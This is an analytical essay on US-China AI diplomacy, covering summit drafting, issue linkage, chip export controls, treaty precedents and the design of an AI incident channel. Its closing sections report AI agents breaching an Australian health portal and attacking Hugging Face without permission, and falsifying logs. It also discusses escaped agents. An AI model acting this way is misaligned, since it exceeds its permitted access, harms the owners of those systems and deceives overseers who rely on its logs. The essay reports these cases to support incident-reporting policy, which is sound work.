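Governments also choose which ministries negotiate. China and the United States placed their AI dialogue under the trade consultations led by He Lifeng and Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, American technology officials met a delegation led by Chinese diplomats responsible for relations with America. The new arrangement pairs officials with similar jobs, and both men can speak to their leaders. But trade officials know little about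 testing models, and they will be tempted to make concessions on one subject in exchange for progress on another.

### The first draft and the order of subjects

The delegation that writes the first draft decides what the others will spend their time on. Anyone who dislikes a sentence must ask for its removal and give a reason, and sentences that nobody challenges stay in. At Camp David in 1978, the Americans wrote a single text for Egypt and Israel, asked both what was wrong with it, and revised it through 23 drafts in 13 days. Because the text came from the Americans, neither side had to accept a proposal from its enemy.

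The Washington summit texts also appear to come from a common draft. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House wording beside that of China's State Council, and the two are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Bessent had proposed the incident channel, so the Americans probably got their subject into the text by being the first to suggest something specific.

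The order of subjects can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three governments, North, East and South, must choose one subject for a summit by majority vote. Their preferences are invented:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Safety testing | Capacity-building | Weapons |
| East | Capacity-building | Weapons | Safety testing |
| South | Weapons | Safety testing | Capacity-building |

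One majority prefers testing to capacity-building, another prefers capacity-building to weapons, and a third prefers weapons to testing. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If North chairs the meeting, it can hold the vote between capacity-building and weapons first. Capacity-building wins that vote, then loses to testing, North's preferred subject. East can prevent this by voting for weapons in the first round, even though capacity-building is its first choice. Weapons would then win both rounds, and East would avoid testing, the result it likes least.

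Most AI talks proceed by consensus, but the order of subjects still matters. Starting with an easy subject lets officials get to know each other and gives leaders something to announce. But if one side wants agreement on that subject more than the other does, settling it first means the other side can no longer trade it for help with a harder one. Singer suggests that Washington and Beijing begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Both governments have reason to want better tests, so neither would lose much leverage by discussing them first.

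### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead the discussion of AI's worst risks, and he invited China despite objections from members of his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. He argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

Sunak limited China's invitation to satisfy his critics. China's vice-minister of science took part on the first day, but on the second Sunak met a smaller group of friendly governments and companies, who agreed without China on testing models before release. He also accepted a declaration that created no duties. In return, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed it. The declaration recognised the danger of catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

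China stayed out of the governments' statement at the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there, according to Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Bletchley's more lasting result was an international scientific report on AI safety, to which experts from both China and the United States contributed.

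France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and made India co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron wanted investment as well as agreement, and announced €109 billion in planned spending on AI in France. He gave safety less attention than Britain had and broadened the summit statement to cover inclusion and the environment. China, India and 56 other countries endorsed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

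Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* gives the same reasons for the British and American refusals, a lack of "operational clarity" and too little attention to national security. Those reasons were closer to the ones Britain stated, while Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation and "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech. Macron probably could not have satisfied both governments with one change, because stronger language on security might have pleased London but annoyed Washington.

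India was more successful at collecting signatures in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first developing country to host one of these summits, and it wanted to shift attention from AI's dangers to its benefits and who has access to them. It also wanted data centres, and its ministers claimed investment pledges of more than $200 billion. Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration because everything in it was voluntary. More than 80 countries endorsed it in all, including China and Britain. India had accepted a text that required little of the frontier states so that both the United States and China would sign.

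A few weeks earlier, Spain had asked for more at its summit in A Coruña, the third on responsible military AI. The organisers wanted states to move from general principles to practices such as testing weapons and keeping clear chains of command. The commitments were non-binding and let states limit what they shared on national security grounds. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea but not the United States or China.

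About 60 countries, including the United States and China, had supported a vaguer text at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. The more detailed demands probably explain part of the fall in support. Bad relations between Washington and Europe in early 2026 also made some governments cautious about signing. The UN resolution on military AI that 171 states supported in October asked for much less.

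A host therefore has to decide whether it needs signatures or commitments. Spain got the clearer text, which its 35 signatories can use to train their own forces, but it does not bind the two countries whose military AI worries the others most. Both of those countries joined India's declaration, but it does not require either to do anything it would not have done anyway.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

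China has built a permanent forum of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published its AI action plan. Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later.

The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and work for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Beijing wanted a forum where it would help set the agenda and developing countries would come to it for technology. To attract them, it promised more cooperation with African, Arab, Latin American and South-East Asian states. It also wrote respect for the UN Charter into the agreement,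 which makes it harder to describe the organisation as a replacement for the UN.

China got founding members and some prestige. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, and Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Russia signed too. dwealth.news' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* also lists Brazil, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa as members, but Xinhua's announcement does not name them.

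None of these countries belongs to the G7, and only China among them builds frontier models. The organisation can therefore spread Chinese technology and training, and perhaps technical standards, but it cannot limit what American companies build. A developing country might join for the training and still take American offers. The members' influence will depend on details that the signing reports leave open, such as who pays the budget, who appoints the staff and whether the host can block a decision. If China pays, appoints the staff and can block decisions, the other members will be able to take part in discussions but will have little control over the agenda.

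### "Super intelligence"

In 2026 Trump decided he disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and began calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said in September that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it.

China did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reports, and its own announcements kept the old term. With this courtesy, Beijing let Trump claim a success on something he cared about, but changed none of its own documents and gave up nothing on chips or safety. Washington also lost little by letting China go on saying "AI". If either had insisted on one name in both languages, the dispute might have delayed the incident channel.

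China and the United States had done something similar in May when they promised "strategic stability", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as based on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the phrase a "mutually useful ambiguity" and finds that the two governments meant different things by it. The ambiguity meant that Washington could advertise deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine.

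This kind of ambiguity does little harm in the name of a meeting but is more dangerous in a promise. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while Trump means all AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Under a rule in those words, an army could argue that it may still use an ordinary program for choosing targets because the program is not SI. The negotiators can keep both names, but any written rule will need to define the systems it covers.

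The same goes for "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Under that definition, neither government would have to report an AI agent that entered a foreign network but was stopped before it did any damage. A government that wants early warning should propose its own definition before the other side's becomes the draft text.

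### When to link subjects and when to separate them

Issue linkage means making agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. It can secure a deal that would fail on its own. In the incident-channel example, government A lost 3 by signing once it counted the damage to its lead. B gained only 3, so it could not fully compensate A and still benefit. Suppose B also guarantees A a supply of minerals, a gain of 6 for A and a loss of 2 for B (these numbers are invented too). A then gains 3 from the package and B gains 1, so both have reason to sign.

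Linkage can also destroy a deal. In the version where A's lead is not at stake, A gains 9 from the channel and B gains 3, so both should agree to it on its own. But suppose B refuses unless A also sells it chips, and the sale would leave B 20 better off and A 15 worse off. A would lose 6 from the combined deal, so it should refuse, and both would miss out on the gains from the channel.

| | A | B |
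|---|---|---|
| Channel alone | +9 | +3 |
| Chips alone | −15 | +20 |
| Both together | −6 | +23 |

A will reject the package, and both will lose the channel. A may suspect that B is bluffing, since B would give up 3 by walking away, but B might walk away anyway to make its next threat more believable.

Adding subjects to a negotiation also adds ways for it to fail. If two subjects each have an 80% chance of agreement, and neither affects the other, negotiators who require agreement on both have a 64% chance of any deal. If they negotiate the subjects separately, they have a 96% chance of agreeing on at least one.

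Linking two subjects makes sense when one side would lose from a deal on one of them alone and the other side can compensate it on the second. If both sides already gain on each subject, it makes sense to negotiate them separately. Domestic ratification complicates this, because the people who lose from a linked deal are often not the people who benefit. A government might gain overall from trading chips for minerals, yet face a legislature that hears only from the committee responsible for chips.

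### Chips for safety

The most discussed linkage in US-China talks on AI is "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer writes that the United States rejected this exchange in 2024 and should reject it again.

He gives little argument for this, but his account of Chinese research suggests one. Chinese laboratories have begun to test for extreme risks for their own reasons, so Washington might trade chips for work that China would do anyway. Such offers could even teach Beijing to hold back on safety until it received one. The exchange is also hard to balance, because China could abandon a promise about testing the day after it received chips that would work for years. And more chips would help China build stronger models, which would make the promised safety measures more necessary.

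China may see no reason to accept serious limits if it gets nothing it wants. According to Asia Times, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted before the September summit that talks without progress on chips would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". He thought the United States wanted the most political gain while giving up as little as possible.

It may also be better to make the exchange early. If America's hold over chips has a half-life of five years, the lowest of the estimates Dodge and Hochberg cite, a concession worth 100 to China today would be worth 50 in 2031. If the United States intends to trade the controls for anything, it should do so while China still needs the chips. Washington has already used up some of this leverage by licensing sales of H200s for a share of the revenue without asking for safety commitments.

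In September 2026 the Americans kept export controls out of the New York talks. Greer said the exclusion covered controls on both AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, these controls were what Beijing had most consistently wanted to discuss. Two years earlier in Geneva, Chinese officials had turned the conversation to export controls, and the meeting produced no agreement. This time the governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel within a week.

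The comparison favours separation but can't prove that it worked. Chinese researchers had become more worried about AI by 2026, there had been a series of alarming incidents, and both leaders wanted a successful summit. Chips were also less separate than Greer's words suggest. The same delegations were discussing tariffs and a truce on rare earths that week, so Chinese negotiators could hope for a reward in the trade talks if they were helpful on AI.

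The separation held even in November, when, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in major military operations three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But it is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place, and a government could quietly protest about chips by postponing it.

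Both arguments have some merit because they concern different kinds of agreement. China and the United States both gain from warning each other about accidents, so Washington has no need to make concessions for an incident channel and Beijing gains little by delaying one. A limit on the strongest models, however, would require China to give up a chance to catch up, and it could reasonably ask for something in return, whether chips or something else.

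### Choosing subjects that give little away

A country can lose from successful talks if they teach its rival how to build better AI. Two papers from 2025 suggest how to choose safer subjects. The first examines what discussing each subject would reveal, and the second examines where the two countries already think alike.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of cooperating in each area of research. Cooperation could advance AI's dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

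| Area | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | A rival learns about chips or data-centre security, or hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the methods in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols, meaning agreed procedures | A rival steers the standard to suit its companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A rival uses the computers for other work or tampers with them | Share testing software instead of computers |
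| Testing of models | A rival learns how to draw out dangerous abilities | Test for false or biased answers, or study what makes a test reliable |

They judge research on verification and protocols to be easier. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, for instance, doesn't require access to anyone's models. Testing is harder because a good test has to get the best performance out of a model, and the methods for doing that can also help anyone who wants a more capable model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers.

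These are judgments about risk, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of each area, and a subject can be safe to discuss because it is unimportant.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, written by governments, companies and others. They read each in its original language, collected 430 passages about risks and ways of governing them, and graded the overlap between the two countries:

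- **strong:** telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and experts
- **moderate:** bias, dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, outside audits, watermarks that identify AI-made content, and tests by people trying to make a model misbehave
- **weak:** privacy, legal liability and rules on disclosing information

The dangers that could kill the most people are only in the middle group. American documents treat chemical and biological weapons as a question of how much AI would help someone build them. A test by a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make such weapons, but a later draft dropped it. American and Chinese delegations could therefore agree to test for "chemical risks" and then run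 quite different tests.

The researchers chose documents written for domestic audiences, which makes the agreement they found more believable than agreement in diplomatic statements. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material comes from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Chinese concern about dangerous AI abilities has also grown since then, so some of the researchers' grades are probably now too high and others too low.

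The two methods work best together. User transparency does well in the second paper but would not help prevent an attack or an accident. Dangerous abilities matter more, but exchanging tests in full could reveal too much. Singer proposes a middle option in which the two sides could discuss how to organise teams that try to make models misbehave, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biology they feed into models.

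Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices, which The Straits Times reported, is similar. The incident channel also fits, because Bucknall and colleagues count standards for reporting incidents among the protocols. But overlap on disclosing information is weak. Washington and Beijing could quickly agree on which incidents to report and still learn of few, because neither has settled what its companies must disclose to their own government.

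## Building an exchange that answers each side's concerns

Suppose government X wants government Y to report serious AI incidents. The reports would be worth 6 to X but cost Y 2, because they would expose weaknesses in Y's systems. Y wants to use the tools with which X tests models for dangerous abilities. That access would be worth 7 to Y and cost X 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | X | Y |
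|---|---|---|
| Y reports incidents | +6 | −2 |
| X shares its testing tools | −3 | +7 |
| Both | +3 | +5 |

Y will report incidents only if it gets something in return, and X will share its tools only on the same condition, so officials who negotiated each subject separately would get neither. The package leaves both better off because each government gives up something that the other values more. If X's loss from sharing the tools were 7 instead of 3, the package would leave X worse off by 1, and Y would have to add something else.

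Bessent's plan for the US-China dialogue covers roughly the same two subjects, warnings and testing methods, but he did not make either depend on the other in the November speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. If both governments gain from the warnings alone, they don't need to link the two. But if China thinks it would lose more than it gained by reporting its accidents, help with testing would be an obvious offer in return.

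### Steps, phases and conditions

X and Y still have to decide who goes first. If Y reports all its incidents for a year and X then withholds its tools, X gains 6 and Y loses 2. They could instead split the exchange into four equal rounds, in each of which Y reports for three months and X then releases a quarter of its tools. Y would then risk only 0.5 in the first round. If X stopped there without releasing any tools, it would gain 1.5, less than the 3 it could gain by completing all four rounds.

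X is still tempted to cheat in the last round. Once Y has made its final reports, X has gained 3.75, and releasing the last tools would reduce that to 3. Cheating would therefore gain X only 0.75, compared with 3 if they had exchanged everything at once. But Y may foresee this and refuse to start the last round, which gives X less reason to cooperate in the round before. The two governments can avoid this problem by leaving the exchange open-ended. Tests go out of date as models improve, so X could keep supplying new ones for as long as Y kept reporting.

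It also helps if each government waits until late in the exchange to hand over anything it can't take back. X can run the tests on its own computers and end Y's access if Y stops reporting, but it can't recall a copy it has given Y.

Governments that start from unequal positions can phase in duties, giving some parties more time to meet the same obligation. They can also make terms conditional, so that one party's duty depends on whether another has met its own. Governments used both methods to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

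### The ozone fund

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators and filled spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out.

China and India each expected tens of millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. Substitutes for CFCs cost more, and a few Western companies controlled the technology. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer, so Chinese and Indian officials thought it unfair to make their people pay to repair it. This was a legitimate concern, since other countries could address it with money and technology without making themselves less safe.

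China and India, with about two billion people between them, also had a lot of leverage. If each person had come to use 0.3 kilograms a year, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of world use in the mid-1980s.

The United States at first opposed a new fund to help developing countries. Officials in George H. W. Bush's administration feared setting a precedent for climate change, where the bill would be far larger. They changed their minds shortly before governments met in London in June 1990 to amend the protocol. Governments addressed the American concern by stating in the London text that the fund was "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental problems.

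Governments set the fund at $160 million for its first three years without China and India, and at $240 million if both joined. Each country could see that joining would add about $40 million, and donors would not pay for a country that stayed away. The money covered "incremental costs", meaning what a factory spent on switching to substitutes beyond what it would have spent anyway. Developing and industrial countries each got seven seats on the committee that ran the fund. Without consensus, a decision needed two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients could run the fund alone.

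India also wanted its obligations to depend on whether the help arrived. Donors worried that this would give any country an excuse to do nothing. Under the compromise, a developing country that could not meet its obligations because help had been inadequate could notify the other countries. Doing so did not by itself excuse the country. The others would decide at their next meeting what to do, and could not start proceedings against it in the meantime.

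China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have refilled the fund about every three years since. China shut down nearly all its CFC production in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. The exchange had flaws. Indian manufacturers complained that foreign companies asked too much for the substitute technology, despite the promise of "fair and most favourable conditions" in the London text. In 2018 scientists found that someone was again producing a banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

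Negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund, which grew when a country joined. If frontier states want a developing country to test AI models before using them in hospitals, they could state how much its membership would add to a fund for testing. A fund would help much less in negotiating limits on frontier models. Manufacturers could replace a CFC with another chemical and still sell refrigerators, but a country that agrees not to build a very powerful model may have no substitute to buy, and nobody knows what the model would have been worth.

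### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The superpowers' 1967 draft had mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pushed for a binding article on disarmament and stronger wording on access to peaceful technology.

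The resulting duties were very uneven. A state without nuclear weapons had to bring an inspection agreement into force within 18 months of starting to negotiate it. The treaty gave the nuclear powers no date for disarmament and appointed nobody to check their progress. Suppliers promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology but could largely decide for themselves what was possible, and they became more restrictive after India's 1974 nuclear test.

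States without nuclear weapons have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, but the treaty's five nuclear powers are all modernising their forces. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to lift their ban on civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty and had built bombs. India thus got much of the access that members had been promised for not building nuclear weapons, while keeping its own.

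American officials can reply that arsenals have fallen by more than 80% from their peak, and that restraint benefits non-nuclear states as well as the superpowers, since Egypt is safer if Saudi Arabia has no bomb. Both points are fair, and they help explain why almost every member has stayed in the treaty. But neither addresses the complaint that only the non-nuclear states' duties came with deadlines and inspectors.

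The strongest leverage that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had was their decision on whether to extend it after its first 25 years. They could have extended it for a series of fixed periods and demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal. Instead, in 1995 they made it permanent in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished a test ban treaty that year, but it has never entered into force. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

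A frontier state may one day ask others not to train powerful models in return for using its own. Those states should then ask for a stated amount of access by a stated date, with regular renewals. They should be more cautious about demanding that their restraint end as soon as a delivery is late, because a dispute over an unpaid bill could then restart a dangerous race. It would be safer to follow the ozone procedure, which suspended punishment while members looked for a remedy.

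### How an agreement ends

Governments accept limits more readily if they know how to get out of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this for a hypothetical agreement in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. None of the eight existing treaties it surveys lists the conditions under which the treaty would end for all members because it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with members that want to leave.

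Finke looks for a "relaxation condition", a test that would tell governments when they could safely raise the cap, and finds drawbacks in every candidate:

- **A fixed date** is easy to check, but companies could prepare to race from the day the cap ended.
- **Several years without serious AI incidents** would also be fairly easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and the safety of weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.
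- **Approval by a council of experts** could reflect the real danger better. Governments may not share the experts' view of which risks matter, however, and could resent the loss of control.
- **A joint international AI project** would reduce competition, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke therefore proposes to postpone the choice. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drew up the conditions. If governments still could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

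Under this plan the cap ends unless governments agree to keep it, so a state that wants to end it need only reject every condition the organisation proposes. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a leading state could keep others behind by refusing, which is the permanent gap that China fears. Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance that the cap would rise by a set amount each year unless they chose otherwise.

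The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up and starting to build, in which case members would need to be free of the agreement before it finished. Four months is short for a treaty, at about the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that earlier researchers compared. It suits a member that fears an outsider better than one that fears another member, because Finke's cap limits training but not chip ownership. A member that left might already have the computers for a much larger model and could start training it as soon as its notice ran out.

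"Extraordinary events" is also a loose standard. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left. An AI agreement could name some events that justify withdrawal, such as a training run above the cap in a country outside the agreement, and let members cite other events if they give longer notice.

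If no outsider could catch up, Finke would drop the right to leave early, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which bound its members until the end of 1936. The treaty is weak support, since Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the first opportunity, which ended the treaty for everyone.

A government loses much less by leaving an incident channel, so the danger is that it will leave in anger. The two sides could agree to give six months' notice before closing the channel and to keep it open if other talks are suspended, although no clause can guarantee that officials will answer calls.

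### Crisis lines in practice

Washington and Beijing have had crisis lines for decades and have often failed to use them. They announced a telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in February 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Beijing did not answer calls after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. It also reports that the defence line went unused when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Setting up a call also takes 48 hours' notice.

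Chinese leaders tend to decide collectively, so an official who answers a crisis call before they have decided has nothing to say. Chinese officers have also argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. On this view, Beijing gains from leaving the Americans a little unsure. Beijing has less reason to keep them unsure about AI, because an escaped agent may be Chinese, and Beijing would then want Washington to believe its explanation. Karson and Koh also think that similar levels of fear on both sides are the best protection against China demanding concessions for taking part.

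In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to use agreed signals and barred them from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at their bridges. Each side would report collisions through its naval attaché, and officers would meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

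Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the South Korean airliner. The agreement probably lasted because it was narrow and useful to both navies. Negotiators had dropped a Soviet proposal for minimum distances between ships because they could not agree on it. The agreement also did not settle who was allowed to sail where, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

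Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use a different model, the 1998 U.S.-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They recommend regular meetings where officials would define incidents, share information, set up warning procedures and review incidents. These are sensible tasks, but China cancelled its meetings under the maritime agreement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. That agreement also gave officers few rules to apply, so much of the meeting time was spent arguing about whether American forces should be near China at all. An AI channel needs its own working rules before the first serious dispute.

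### An incident channel for AI

Biden and Xi discussed an emergency line for AI at Woodside in 2023, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Trump's officials revived the idea in May 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Their September agreement formally created a channel, but Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, says that the summit may be remembered as a "fatal blunder" that put ceremony before action. That judgment will be fair only if the two governments fail to write the missing rules.

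#### What triggers a warning

Karson and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude problems that develop slowly and attacks clearly carried out by a state. Their definition would keep the line free for emergencies, but it would miss many accidents that one government might mistake for spying. Triolo's proposed trigger, an agent that enters a system in either country without permission, would cover those accidents. That trigger also needs some limit, because automated programs probe government websites all the time, and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm the staff.

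The two governments could meet both needs with several levels of warning. Karson and Koh propose three tiers. The design below also has three, but its triggers and deadlines are only illustrative.

| Level | Trigger | Deadline once a government knows |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An AI system is damaging power, hospitals, banks or other essential services, or has reached anything connected with nuclear weapons | One hour |
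| Prompt | An AI agent has entered a government or essential system without permission, even if someone stopped it | 24 hours |
| Routine | Near misses and lessons from earlier incidents | Next regular meeting |

The two governments must also decide whose incidents to report. Before the September summit, officials were considering warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. In his November speech, Bessent spoke only of each country's own models. Reporting only on those would leave a large gap, because anyone can download a published Chinese model and run it in an American data centre, probably without the developer's knowledge. Each government should therefore report incidents that start on computers in its territory as well as those that involve its companies' models.

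#### Who receives it

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the line, since governments often cut military contacts first when relations worsen. On the American side, they suggest the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They wrote before Bessent and He Lifeng took charge of the dialogue, but the technical agencies would still have to staff the line because trade officials could not tell an escaped agent from an ordinary hacker.

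The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a separate military hotline for AI. Armed forces need to talk about their own drones, but a government under attack may not know whether the AI agent in its network belongs to an army or a start-up. It should therefore have one number to call, with staff who can pass the message on. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. For that to happen at night, the staff would need standing permission to wake them.

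An article in Lawfare suggests that the two governments could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. This would be quicker to arrange, but it would not fix the 48-hour delay or the lack of technical staff.

#### How fast, and in what form

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages, which gave translators time to work and left both sides with the same record. Written forms would also suit AI incidents. Staff can send one before they know everything, mark it as provisional and correct it later. They should send test messages every day so that they notice if the line goes silent and already know the procedure when a crisis comes.

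#### What to withhold

A warning should give the receiving government enough information to stop the damage but not enough to repeat the attack. The sender can give the time, the systems affected, and the accounts and network addresses that the agent used, and say whether its government authorised the action. It can withhold the model itself, the instructions that started the agent and the details of any unrepaired software flaw. It could report the flaw to the software's maker instead. Withholding all this addresses much of the fear that a rival would use warnings to plan attacks. Triolo thinks that the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

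Karson and Koh would keep the question of who was responsible out of the channel, which goes too far in one respect. A government should not use the channel to accuse its rival, but often the most useful thing it can say is that the agent belonged to a company in its country and that no official sent it. The receiver can't take this on trust and would need a way to verify it.

An international body with the power to demand reports is very unlikely because the White House opposes global governance of AI. If governments report through a voluntary channel instead, the only penalty for a government that stays silent is that its rival will trust it less next time.

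#### Reporting at home

A government can only pass on the incidents it knows about. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 reportable incidents happen in a country each year, companies tell their government about 30% of them, and the government passes on 80% of those reports to another country. The other country learns of 12 incidents. If the government passed on every report, the other country would learn of 15. If companies instead reported 90% and the government still passed on 80%, the other country would learn of 36.

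Triolo says that domestic reporting must come first. Karson and Koh agree that such reporting is weak in both countries, but they would start on the channel now because mature systems may take too long to develop. They are probably right to start now, since the two governments can agree on forms and contacts while they write their own rules. But opening the channel too far ahead of those rules could do harm, because each government would think the other was hiding information that it did not have.

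Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to the channel. A 2025 California law gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics in its national emergency plan last year, but a disaster response plan doesn't oblige companies to report near misses. Both governments would need rules that get reports to a national office within hours.

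Companies will also hide mistakes if reporting them leads straight to a fine. American pilots who report an unintentional error to a NASA programme within ten days usually avoid a penalty. AI companies could get similar protection for reporting mistakes promptly, though not for deliberate or reckless acts.

### The Australian health portal

Australia is an American ally, so its government was unlikely to mistake the OpenAI agent's breach of its health data portal for an act of war. China's government might have made that mistake if the same agent had entered a Chinese portal.

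Under Karson and Koh's definition, Washington might not have to say anything, because the breach didn't require a large-scale response. Under Chan's proposal, whether Washington had to report the breach would depend on whether it did serious harm. Chinese officials would see an American program inside a government database of medical records, as they would in an intelligence operation. The prompt level in the design above would require a warning within 24 hours.

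But the 24 hours begin only when the American government knows. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. With a similar delay, China would discover a breach about a week before Washington could report it. The design therefore also needs a rule that either government may ask the other whether an intrusion came from its territory or companies, and must get a first answer within a day, even if that answer is "we are still checking".

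The first answer might also be wrong. The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs, so a company that relied on its agents' logs could mislead China even if it reported its findings truthfully. OpenAI would have to keep logs that its agents can't alter, and Washington would have to label its early findings as provisional.

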